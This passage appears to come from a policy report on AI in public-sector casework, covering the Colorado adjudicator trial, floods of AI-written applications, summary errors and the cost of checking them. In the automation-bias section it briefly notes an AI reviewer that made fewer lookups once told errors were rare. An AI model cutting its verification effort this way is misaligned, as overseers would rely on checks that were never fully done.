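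Adjudicators finished an average of four seconds sooner with the tool. The p-value was 0.8, meaning that if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 80% of the time. These two figures imply that the true average saving for these adjudicators was probably less than a minute per questionnaire, so a large saving in this group is unlikely even though the trial was small.

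The reviewers saw no clear difference in quality between questionnaires written with and without the tool (p = 0.37). Questionnaires written with the tool were longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8 (p = 0.002). Adjudicators sent follow-up questions in 87% of claims either way, so easier drafting did not lead them to contact more people. They wrote about 13% more questions in the same time, so some of the time the tool saved may have gone into the extra questions. This is a benefit only if those questions are useful enough to justify the work of answering them.

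The tool sped up some easy claims by helping adjudicators confirm that there was little to ask, but those claims took only two to five minutes anyway. On complicated claims, adjudicators saved time on drafting but spent it editing the draft to focus on the details that mattered. They sent only 22% of drafts unchanged and almost never discarded one. The editing was worthwhile, because reviewers clearly preferred the edited questionnaires to the model's drafts. The trial timed drafting, checking and correction together, so the four-second saving already accounts for the time spent checking and correcting.

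All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly and two said sometimes. Only half thought it saved them time, and their answers to that question were a more accurate guide to time savings than a satisfaction score would have been. One wrote that the tool was "pretty cool overall" but doubted that it saved much time.

### Why the model beat the old questionnaires but didn't help

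In 54% of cases, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires that Colorado had actually sent, and in 31% they preferred Colorado's. This seems at odds with the finding that the model did not help the people who used it, but the other comparisons explain most of the discrepancy.

| Comparison | Pairs | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool, or adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear difference (p = 0.37) |
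| Adjudicator with tool, or model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with tool (p < 0.001) |
| Model alone, or questionnaire originally sent | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator alone, or questionnaire originally sent | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) |

Adjudicators working without AI beat Colorado's old questionnaires by a slightly wider margin than the model did, and reviewers also preferred the unaided adjudicators' work to that of the model alone. The model therefore had little to add to the work of these eight adjudicators under the trial's conditions. Its advantage over the old questionnaires is also less certain than it looks from the percentages, since the p-value of 0.1 falls short of the usual threshold of 0.05.

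A before-and-after study would have been badly misleading. If Colorado had given the tool to the same eight adjudicators and compared their work with work done using the old questionnaires, it would have seen a large improvement and probably credited the AI. The Brazilian results are hard to interpret for the same reason, because new methods, new training and a manager's close attention arrived together with the chatbots.

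Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons why adjudicators did so much better in the trial than in ordinary work. The participants may have been more skilled than average, since the state recruited them based on interest, availability and managers' choices. They also worked in better conditions, with no backlog to hurry them and software that put the relevant information in one place. Finally, people may take more care when they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The trial can't show how much each of these mattered. If having the information in one place accounted for most of the improvement, for example, the state could improve its questionnaires by fixing its software, without using a language model.

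Under any of the three explanations, the trial could understate how much the tool would improve quality in an ordinary office. Magesh and colleagues think the tool would probably help during a surge in claims, when agencies hire many inexperienced people. That prediction seems reasonable, but an adjudicator in a hurry would probably edit less, and the trial showed that editing improved the drafts.

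Some direct evidence suggests that the tool helps weaker performers. Two adjudicators said it often helped them identify topics they might otherwise have missed. With the tool, they asked roughly one more question per claim, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted work to their unaided work (p < 0.001, from 96 comparisons). Their questionnaires had been clearly worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. This could matter more to claimants than an average time saving, because a person's chance of receiving benefits shouldn't depend on which adjudicator handles the claim.

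But the finding comes from only two adjudicators. The researchers also grouped adjudicators by their later comments on the tool, not by experience, so the result does not show that newer staff benefit most, although the researchers suggest this. A trial that recruited new staff and randomly assigned the tool could settle the question fairly cheaply, since an effect as large as this one would be easy to detect.

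### Would a better model save more time?

Eight adjudicators from one state are a narrow basis for conclusions about casework in general. Experiments inside government are often this small, and Magesh and colleagues point to an influential study of algorithmic advice in court that involved a single judge. They also cite a randomised trial outside government with a result somewhat similar to theirs. In that trial, AI-written clinical notes were longer and often better than doctors' own, but contained factual errors and did not clearly save time.

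A more serious limit is the model used. Colorado required claimants' data to stay inside the state's own computing environment, so the researchers used two versions of Llama-3 8B, a small open model that an agency can run itself. As of late 2026, models of that kind are far behind the best commercial and open models. Adjudicators spent much of their editing time making up for the model's weakness in picking out the important details of a complicated claim, which a current model would probably do more reliably. The four seconds are therefore not good evidence of what AI can do for casework today.

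It is hard to estimate how much more time a better model would save. The old model already produced drafts quickly, so adjudicators spent most of the remaining time reading the claim, deciding what to ask and editing. Better drafts reduce the editing, but adjudicators still have to read the claim to know whether the questions are right. The researchers did not report reading and editing time separately. A better model could make adjudicators much faster if editing took up most of their time, but it would save little if reading did, unless they began to read less carefully.

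Test scores won't show how much time a new model saves either. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents, using a language model to help with the screening. The review looked for tests that use realistic public-sector tasks, follow a process through its connected steps, and report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all the criteria. Even a perfect test of the model would leave out the adjudicator, whose editing decided the result in Colorado. To find out, an agency will have to run a trial like Colorado's with the new model. The crossover design makes that feasible even with a handful of staff.

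Such a trial should also measure more than drafting time. Fact-finding in a disputed claim can take weeks because the parties take time to answer and their answers often prompt further questions. If the extra half-question in the longer questionnaires sometimes makes a second round unnecessary, the adjudicator would still save only four seconds on the first questionnaire, but she wouldn't have to write another, and the claimant might get a decision a week sooner. Magesh and colleagues had hoped to reduce the number of rounds, but they could not observe whether this happened because their adjudicators were working on old claims and the parties would not be answering the questionnaires.

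## Does time saved on each file shorten queues or lower costs?

A faster adjudicator may not change when the warehouse worker gets her money or what the benefit office costs next year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a disputed claim takes 21 days from filing to decision. The file waits 14 days for the worker and her former employer to answer questions and nearly seven days for the adjudicator to start work, which takes one hour. A tool that halves that hour brings the decision forward by 30 minutes if nothing else changes.

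Magesh and colleagues, whose tool saved Colorado's adjudicators four seconds per questionnaire, say back-and-forth with claimants is the main source of administrative delay. They suggest using a model to point out missing information while the claimant is filling in the form, but this idea still needs testing.

Offices can also save time without deciding more cases. British civil servants with Copilot reported saving 26 minutes a day, but someone who saves two minutes on each of 13 emails doesn't get an unbroken half-hour to decide another claim. Some of the time may go into longer documents, such as Colorado's questionnaires.

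### How four minutes can save a day

The seven days on the adjudicator's desk are a different matter. A small saving can shorten that wait a great deal, as the simplest formula in queueing theory shows:

> average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

An office's capacity is the number of cases it can decide per day when it has work to do. A case's time in the system runs from its arrival to its decision. The average number of open cases equals the average time in the system multiplied by average daily arrivals.

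| | Arrivals per day | Capacity per day | Average time | Open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 9.5 | 10 | 2 days | 19 |
| With the tool | 9.5 | 11 | 0.67 days | 6.3 |
| With the tool, 10% more cases | 10.45 | 11 | 1.8 days | 19 |
| The same, but each case takes 10% longer | 10.45 | 10 | keeps rising | keep rising |

Handling 10 cases in an eight-hour day leaves 48 minutes for each, and handling 11 leaves just under 44. Saving a little over four minutes per case brings the average decision forward by 1.33 working days, because the wait depends on spare capacity, which triples from 0.5 to 1.5 cases a day. Even the 4% net gain in the invented benefit office would cut the average wait from two days to about 1.1, if all of it became extra capacity.

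If arrivals then rise by 10%, the average time climbs back to 1.8 days and the office again has 19 open cases. If each case also takes 10% longer because applicants send in more text, arrivals exceed capacity and the formula no longer applies. The backlog then grows by 0.45 cases a day, or about 110 in a working year if nothing changes.

The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, so they vary widely. It also assumes that the office works like a single official taking one case at a time, that nobody withdraws, and that the office has run this way long enough for the averages to settle. Real offices break most of these assumptions. When a factory closes, for example, hundreds of claims arrive in the same week, and waits are longer than the formula predicts. But in more realistic models,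 waits still rise steeply as arrivals approach capacity.

The tool also has to speed up the step that holds up the others. If adjudicators can decide 11 cases a day but the team that checks wage records can finish only 10, the extra capacity goes unused. The formula also leaves out the 14 days spent waiting for replies. An agency that wants to predict what a tool will do for its claimants should first find out where its files wait, probably from its case-tracking system.

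### When applying costs almost nothing

The 10% rise in arrivals could happen in practice, because AI can make it easier to file a case. According to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, a person can use an AI agent to appeal against a council tax band with one click, for about 12 pence. Such an appeal used to take enough effort to put off many people, including some with good cases.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, study what happens when making a request no longer takes effort. They define agentic flooding as AI agents causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

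Researchers used a language model to search 13 areas of government in 12 countries and found 2,288 candidate services. To enter the dataset, a service needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence of a matching change in demand, and a public statement from an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. A human reviewer checked the cases before they were added. The final 84 cases come from 11 jurisdictions and include courts, benefit offices and consultations on local building plans.

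Government officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases. In 87% of cases, the AI only wrote text, which a person then submitted by hand. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. The longer requests deserve as much attention as the extra ones because they reduce the number of requests an official can decide in a day.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. But those officials may not be independent, since they read the same news and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog. The search also looked only for surges, so it can't show how common flooding is. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT appeared. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge these limits, make no causal claim, and describe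 the strain so far as moderate.

### What the counts show

Duisburg's social court hears benefit disputes from an area of about 2.3 million people. According to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), urgent applications rose 53% in 2025, from 705 to 1,080, and much of the evidence points to applicants' use of AI. Many applicants have no lawyer and use free chatbots to write to the court. Their submissions are often extremely long, and judges regularly find that they rely on invented laws or judgments.

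Schmitz and colleagues mention German social courts that attribute a 55% rise in caseload largely to AI. In Duisburg, only urgent applications rose by roughly that much, and they made up a tenth of new cases. New cases overall rose by 13%. The court also attributes some of the urgent applications to a regional authority that had changed its practice on paying for assistants for children in daycare.

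The court completed 7.9% fewer cases in 2025, mainly because it had fewer judges. The number of full-time equivalent judges fell from 31.3 to 29.4, while completions per judge fell by only 2%, so the time spent reading chatbot-generated text had a smaller effect. Open cases rose by 4.4%. The average length of a lawsuit fell from 14.8 months to 13.65, but that may not mean the court got faster. Such an average normally covers only finished cases, so a surge in new cases can lower it at first, because the quick ones finish within the year and the slow ones don't.

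Other courts in the same state also received more cases. New cases at the Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen rose by 15%, according to its *Pressemappe 2026* (2026), and its judges increasingly report AI-written submissions, though people rarely label them as AI-written. Across North Rhine-Westphalia, lawsuits in the social courts rose by 9% to 66,308 in 2025, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). But they had fallen in each of the previous six years and were still a quarter below their level in 2018, before chatbots existed.

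The American evidence is stronger. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving people without lawyers had been about 11% for two decades, but it reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. These cases didn't end any sooner, and by mid-2025 the number of court record entries per court during their first 180 days was 158% higher than before capable chatbots.

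Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before chatbots, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The rise in self-represented cases came in areas where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, such as consumer credit, and was essentially absent from patent and securities cases. Easier writing would produce that pattern, and a general rise in litigation would be less likely to.

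Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* correctly objects that the data cannot prove that AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy also say they have not identified a causal effect, since everybody got access to the chatbots at the same time. But *The New Pro Se*, which analysed about 2.8 million filings, found almost the same rise, from 11.3% to 16.9%, and the rise remained after adjusting for earlier trends. AI probably explains a large part of the increase. It is much less certain that the new litigants benefit, since Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that people without lawyers still very rarely win.

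The evidence from freedom-of-information offices is harder to interpret. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) reports that British central government received a record 94,526 requests in 2025, 14% more than the year before. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the system, says public bodies are seeing more AI-generated requests, some of which misquote the law. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, thinks AI is probably one cause of the increase. But in the first quarter of 2026, requests fell by 10% from a year earlier, to 20,592, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). Chatbots had not become worse or more expensive, so something else must also affect the number of requests.

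An office that works faster can still fall further behind if demand rises. US agencies processed a record 1,635,055 information requests in fiscal 2025, but they received 1,707,197, up 13.7%, according to the US Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. The number of requests waiting therefore grew by about 72,000.

AI can also increase demand by telling people where to complain. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54%, and believes this is partly because AI tools recommend the office. Full inquiries rose by only 19%, so many of the extra complaints probably needed little work. Australia's financial complaints body received 23% more complaints in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and says that some AI-written ones contain irrelevant or inaccurate material,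 according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* (2026). Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman also has record demand, but its *Annual report 2025 to 2026* attributes this to more people feeling let down by health and government services.

### Fees, forms and more AI

An agency facing a surge in applications can reduce the number it receives or raise its capacity. The quickest way to reduce the number is to make applying harder again, with fees, in-person appointments or limits on requests. Governments took steps like these in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. For example, Japanese authorities used IP addresses to block submissions to a public consultation.

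These measures usually work, but they have the most effect on people they aren't meant to deter. A fee that a company sending hundreds of requests would barely notice may stop a poor claimant from sending one. A fee also does little to limit the length of submissions. Some people in the German social courts attached 4,000 pages, and someone who has paid a fee can still do that.

In 21 cases governments responded with AI tools, mostly for a single step such as sorting public comments or spotting fake medical certificates. This could lead to exchanges between AI tools at public expense, with an official still having to read both sides. Schmitz and colleagues see more promise in redesigning services, with structured forms instead of open text boxes and a digital identity that lets the agency limit repeat requests. Such changes can take years, though, and in the 13 cases they classify as redesign,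 governments made only small changes. Agencies that don't act before the surge will probably end up charging fees.

### Delay does harm too

So far the harm from AI assistance has mostly come from errors, but a late decision can hurt someone as badly as a wrong one. Magesh and colleagues note that the share of US unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic. As of 2017, injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and an estimated 7% died before they got one. Global News reports that some Canadian taxpayers waited up to 47 weeks for a correction to their tax return, more than double the official standard.

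An agency that rejects a useful tool because it makes mistakes is therefore choosing to keep these waits, and officials with too many cases also make mistakes. Both points seem important, especially in a crisis, when a modest increase in capacity can determine whether a backlog grows or shrinks.

Faster decisions can do more harm than good if more of them are wrong. Suppose the tool brings all 50,000 decisions in the invented benefit office forward by two days, saving claimants 100,000 days of waiting. Suppose the office also makes 500 more wrong decisions a year. If these are all refusals that take 200 days to reverse on appeal, they add 100,000 days of waiting. The total wait is unchanged, but claimants are worse off overall, because most people can manage for two more days without a payment, while someone who goes 200 days without one can lose her home.

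A benefit office can use the tool to speed up approvals and leave every likely refusal to an official with time to read the file. Some people will receive money they shouldn't, but the office can try to recover it. A drug regulator can't do the same, because a hasty approval can injure people.

### Can an agency bank the savings?

Time that a tool saves can go into faster decisions, more thorough ones or a smaller payroll, but the same hour can't go into all three. Reducing the payroll is the hardest because the time saved is spread across many people. Saving 26 minutes a day for each of 20,000 civil servants is equivalent to about 1,170 full-time posts, but it frees only about 6% of each person's day. A team of 17 could give up one post only if its members do interchangeable work, the time savings are real and a manager reorganises the work.

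Savings and costs also appear in different budgets. In the invented benefit office, with reviewers catching 80% of errors, adjudicators save 14,000 hours a year after checking and correction, or almost nine posts at 1,600 hours each. But the extra undetected errors add 10,000 hours of work for appeals staff and others, and governance takes another 2,000. The net saving is 2,000 hours, or just over one post, before the cost of the software. If the finance department removes nine adjudicators on the basis of their time sheets, the appeals office and others handling the errors will be more than six people short.

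The British trials of Copilot and the asylum tools did not show that any savings had reduced spending. In FedScoop's *The government's AI efficiency numbers look good. That should worry you*, the technology executive Jonathan Aberman points out that shorter processing times and lower costs per transaction measure only throughput. He also cites a recent report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, on how four large agencies acquire AI. He says the office found that the agencies fail to share what they learn, but this finding is about purchasing and does not show whether the tools paid for themselves.

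Aberman points out that US agencies have already lost many staff, and their leaders now have to show efficiency gains with the people who remain. Because the cuts came first, a smaller payroll is evidence that AI saved money only if the office still decides as many cases, as quickly and as accurately, as it did with more staff.

Even if AI reduces staff costs, higher benefit payments may outweigh the saving. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past, according to Schmitz and colleagues, and many eligible people never claim. If chatbots helped 500 more people a year to make valid claims worth $5,000 each, payments would rise by $2.5 million, many times the cost of the one post that the invented office saves. It would be odd to call this a failure, since those people were entitled to the money, but a finance ministry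 that had counted on AI to reduce spending would have to fund the increase.

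## What mistakes do AI tools make in case files, and what does checking cost?

In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, tested whether a language model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Amazon Web Services ran the five-week test using Meta's Llama2-70B, according to Information Age. Assessors scored summaries written by people and by the model, without knowing which were which. The news site interest.co.nz reported that the human summaries scored 81% and the model's 47%.

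Some of the model's summaries contained analysis that wasn't in the submission. Others left out passages about ASIC, missed a firm's central point or opened with a minor recommendation on government procurement. Assessors thought the tool might create more work than it saved, because someone would have to check its facts and because the original submissions sometimes presented the information better.

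Llama 2 is now very old, so the two scores are mostly of historical interest. The complaints are still useful because they cover most of the ways a summary can fail. Some of those failures take far longer to find than others.

### Four kinds of error

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an adjudicator takes 45 minutes to read the warehouse worker's 30-page file and 15 minutes to write a summary. A tool produces a summary in seconds, with 12 statements and a page reference for each.

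| Error | Example | How to find it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A company policy that isn't in the file | Look up every reference | 2 minutes |
| Misstatement | "She resigned", where the page has "we let her go" | Compare every statement with its page | 12 minutes |
| Omission or wrong emphasis | No mention of the supervisor's text message | Read the whole file | 45 minutes |
| Error of judgement | Too much weight on the employer's letter | Read the file and weigh the evidence again | 45 minutes or more |

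Looking up the references and comparing the statements against them takes 14 minutes, so the tool saves 46 minutes of the original hour. If the adjudicator also reads the file to check for omissions, checking takes 59 minutes in total and the tool saves only one. She could save a few more minutes by combining the steps, but only a few, because reading took up most of the original hour.

Someone checking the summary can look up an invented policy, but nothing in the summary shows that a text message has been left out. Wrong emphasis takes just as long to find. If the message appears in the last line among "other communications", every statement in the summary is true, and only someone who has read the file can tell that the message should have come first. The 15 minutes of checking in the hypothetical benefit office would cover looking up references and comparing statements, but almost none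 of the reading needed to find omissions or wrong emphasis.

### Invented sources

In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the government's employment department. Paoli (2025) wrote in Fortune that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The refund was just over A$97,000 on a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

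Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model and said the corrections did not affect the report's findings. That may be true, but readers need accurate references to check it. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte report for a Canadian government also contained fabricated research. Both documents were consultants' reports rather than decisions on individual cases. Looking up the references before publication would have exposed the invented papers.

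Invented sources have become much rarer, but the decline has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the roughly 8,000 case citations in the responses. GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but the later GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. Liu and colleagues conclude that better models will not eliminate the problem.

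That may be too pessimistic for casework in which the tool can search the rules it cites. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Access to a search tool raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six, and the best model reached 7.78 out of 10. The scores rate the whole legal answer, so they don't show how often a model invented a source. But a benefit office mostly cites statutes and its own rules, and an ordinary program can check whether a cited section exists.

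*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) repeats an older finding that commercial legal search tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The original study, *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, counted any answer that included a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, so the figure covers much more than invented cases. *Commit or Abstain?* also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That total can rise even if error rates fall, because more people now use AI to write to courts.

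Measured rates of invented citations also depend heavily on the database that researchers use to check them. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked identical text against two versions of one national legal registry, built ten weeks apart. The apparent rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the four AI systems changed. An agency that finds a high rate should first check that its list of real sources is complete.

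### Real sources, wrong statements

A tool can cite a real document and still misreport it. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in Britain's public sector. One described a social worker who asked Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it "called out something completely different". If she hadn't read it, the interviewee said, her client might not have received the right care plan. The account is second-hand and gives no detail about the mistake, and it's hard to know how common such incidents are. Interviewees also said that councils rarely discuss error rates or rework when they assess their AI tools.

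Use of the wrong version of a law is harder to spot, because a tool can quote a real provision accurately and still be wrong about the case. In one of the Thai cases, a woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the law did not then list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave a model the facts with today's text, its answer was that the sister should receive the money. With the older text, the same model's answer matched the court's decision.

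Across 13 open models, using the current text of an amended law instead of the version that applied to the case lowered the average score by 0.25 points out of 10, or by 0.45 when the amendment changed the rule and not just its wording. These averages are small, but a changed rule can reverse the result of an individual claim. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions in the study cite law that has since changed, so the problem is common. Benefit offices face it too, with backdated claims and appeals. A reviewer who checks the draft against the current rulebook will miss the error because the two match, so the tool has to search for the rules in force on the relevant date.

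### What the summary leaves out

The most detailed measurements of omissions come from medicine, where AI tools turn recorded consultations into notes and condense hospital records. This resembles casework, where one person acts on another's summary of a long record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in AI-written notes.

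*One note in three* (2026), a companion study, tested three commercial tools on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31% contained at least one verified failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the three tools also described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls.

AI-written summaries of hospital records look even worse. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed suspected omissions in 25 summaries. In 24, they agreed on at least one clinically important omission.

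Models have improved at summarising since the ASIC test. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared experts' summaries of medical literature with those of Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Sonnet scored 9.12 out of 10 for correctness against the experts' 9.14, 8.40 for completeness against 8.86, and 7.34 for usefulness against 8.14. None of these differences was statistically significant, so Sonnet may have been as good as the experts. If it did fall short, it was through omissions rather than errors. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) similarly found that some AI summaries of patents lacked essential content, though they contained nothing invented.

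Omissions will probably persist longer than other errors, because every summary must leave things out, and choosing what to leave out requires a view of what matters. Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade the importance of the same medical details. Their agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66. An agency can apply this result with little effort by listing the facts that every summary of a given kind of claim must include. For a disputed dismissal, the list would start with every document about who ended the job.

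Errors of judgement are the hardest to measure, since experts often disagree about the right answer. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency to test whether language models could track families' progress using caseworkers' notes. The models could flag some signs of progress or delay, but they missed developments that take a social worker's training to recognise, and caseworkers most wanted help with those. The researchers used Llama 3.1 because the notes had to stay on local machines. A current model would probably do better.

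Better models have mostly removed the errors that were easiest to find, so the improvement has been very uneven. In legal drafting, invented citations have fallen from about one in four to between one in eighty and one in fifteen, depending on the model. No comparable figures over time exist for omissions, but they remain common in tools that hospitals and doctors could use today.

### People make mistakes too

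A tool that makes mistakes may still be better than the official it assists. Magesh and colleagues, who ran the Colorado trial, cite error rates of 20% to 40% in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation programme and 44% among refusals of US food assistance.

Both figures need some care. Magesh and colleagues attribute the first to a Government Accountability Office report on improper payments. Their reference dates the report to 2008, but its number, GAO-01-1016, would place it in 2001 under the office's numbering, so the figure is about two decades old. The second comes from the US Department of Agriculture's "SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates". As the title suggests, this rate covers procedural faults as well as wrong outcomes, so it doesn't show that 44% of the refused households were entitled to help.

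Giving people and tools the same task is more informative. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 questions about American law to four AI products and a group of practising lawyers. The products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers lost some points because their answers were short, and vendors could withdraw before publication, which may have made the products look better. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, mainly those that depended on context or judgement. Even so, this is decent evidence that AI tools had caught up with lawyers on ordinary legal research more than a year ago.

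People also leave things out. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard is strict, since a good short note can omit a lot. But an agency judging whether an AI summary is good enough should compare it with what its own staff write rather than with a perfect summary.

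A tool's repeated mistakes are harder for a second reader to catch than officials' scattered mistakes, even at the same error rate. Suppose each of two officials misses a kind of error 20% of the time. If their lapses are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if both rely on a summary that leaves out the text message, the second official adds no protection.

Shared errors can also affect many people before anyone stops them. In 2013, Michigan introduced a model to detect fraud in unemployment claims that led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. It was a much older kind of system than today's language models, but the case is a good reason for an agency to check whether its tool's errors cluster in one type of claim, as well as how many there are.

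### Cheaper ways to check

Page references are the simplest improvement. Some Home Office staff complained that the asylum summaries lacked them. In the invented file, if finding the source of each of the 12 statements took one minute with a page reference and four without, adding references would cut the comparison from 48 minutes to 12. Printing the relevant extract beside each statement should save a little more, and a simple program without AI can confirm that the extract appears word for word on the cited page. These changes don't shorten the 45 minutes of reading, and an accurate extract can still mislead if the next paragraph contradicts it.

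A second model can check the first one's work for errors. Liu and colleagues planted false citations and misquotations in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked AI agents to find them. GPT-5 found 84%, but only 41% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.8, working in a different system, found 63%, and 76% of its flags were right. Errors are rarer in everyday files than in the test, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms, and someone has to investigate every flag.

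Access to documents mattered as much as the model's intelligence. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the genuine citations that were missing from a free legal database, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 also found only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because many free copies of judgments have no page numbers. An agency checking a summary against its own file has every page, so its checker should do better. But a checker that does well in a test may do worse at work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which GPT-5.2's score for spotting fake references, which takes false alarms into account, fell from 96% on generated examples to 33% on real ones.

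AI checkers are much worse at detecting omissions than false statements. Fox and colleagues made flawed copies of accurate medical notes, removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. They then tested whether eight AI checkers scored each flawed copy lower than the original, which guessing would achieve half the time. The checkers succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the copy contained a false statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions or having several checkers vote barely helped. Fox and colleagues argue that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to examine.

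The researchers got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions flagged 37% of the notes with a missing fact and 6% of complete ones. In an office with 1,000 summaries, 300 of them incomplete, it would flag about 111 of the incomplete ones and 43 of the complete ones. Staff could then reread 154 files instead of 1,000, but they would miss 189 incomplete summaries.

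*OmitEHR* instead gives the reviewer a ranked list of facts that may be missing. At least one of the two clinicians considered 56% of its top ten suggestions meaningful, compared with 33% for a checker built on GPT-5-mini. If the adjudicator spent a minute on each of ten such suggestions, checking the warehouse worker's summary would take 24 minutes instead of 59, and the tool would save her 36 minutes. But 56% is the share of suggestions that were worth reading, not the share of omissions that the tool found. To learn what share it found, an agency would have to pay staff to read a random sample of files in full. That is expensive, but far cheaper than reading every file, and the sample would also show whether the omissions cluster in one kind of claim.

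## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

In the invented benefit office, AI assistance saves time overall only if reviewers catch at least 78% of the wrong drafts. Whether real reviewers catch that many depends partly on how they treat a machine's advice, how much time they have, and what happens to them when they disagree with it.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led them to reject it. It leads to two kinds of error. An adjudicator makes an error of omission if the summary of the warehouse worker's claim leaves out the supervisor's text message and she therefore never looks for it. She makes an error of commission if the draft says the worker resigned and she accepts this with a contrary letter in front of her. Selective adherence is a different problem, in which people follow advice when it fits what they already believe.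 An adjudicator who thinks warehouse workers tend to quit on impulse might accept a draft refusal at once but examine a draft approval line by line.

Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. An adjudicator who spends 40 minutes on each claim handles 12 a day. If 10% of the drafts are wrong, she sees more than one error a day. At 1% she sees one roughly every eight working days, and at 0.1% one roughly every four months. Almost every check then confirms that the draft was fine, which makes the next check feel pointless. Lijo's AI reviewer made fewer lookups when told that errors were rare, and a tired person could easily do the same.

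But a more accurate tool can make up for much of a reviewer's inattention. If only 1% of drafts were wrong and the reviewer had stopped checking them, 1% of decisions would contain an error, compared with 2% in the hypothetical office. A drug regulator probably couldn't accept that arrangement, because its reviewers are there mainly to catch rare, dangerous errors.

### What experiments have found

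The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In each of 12 rounds, they chose between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

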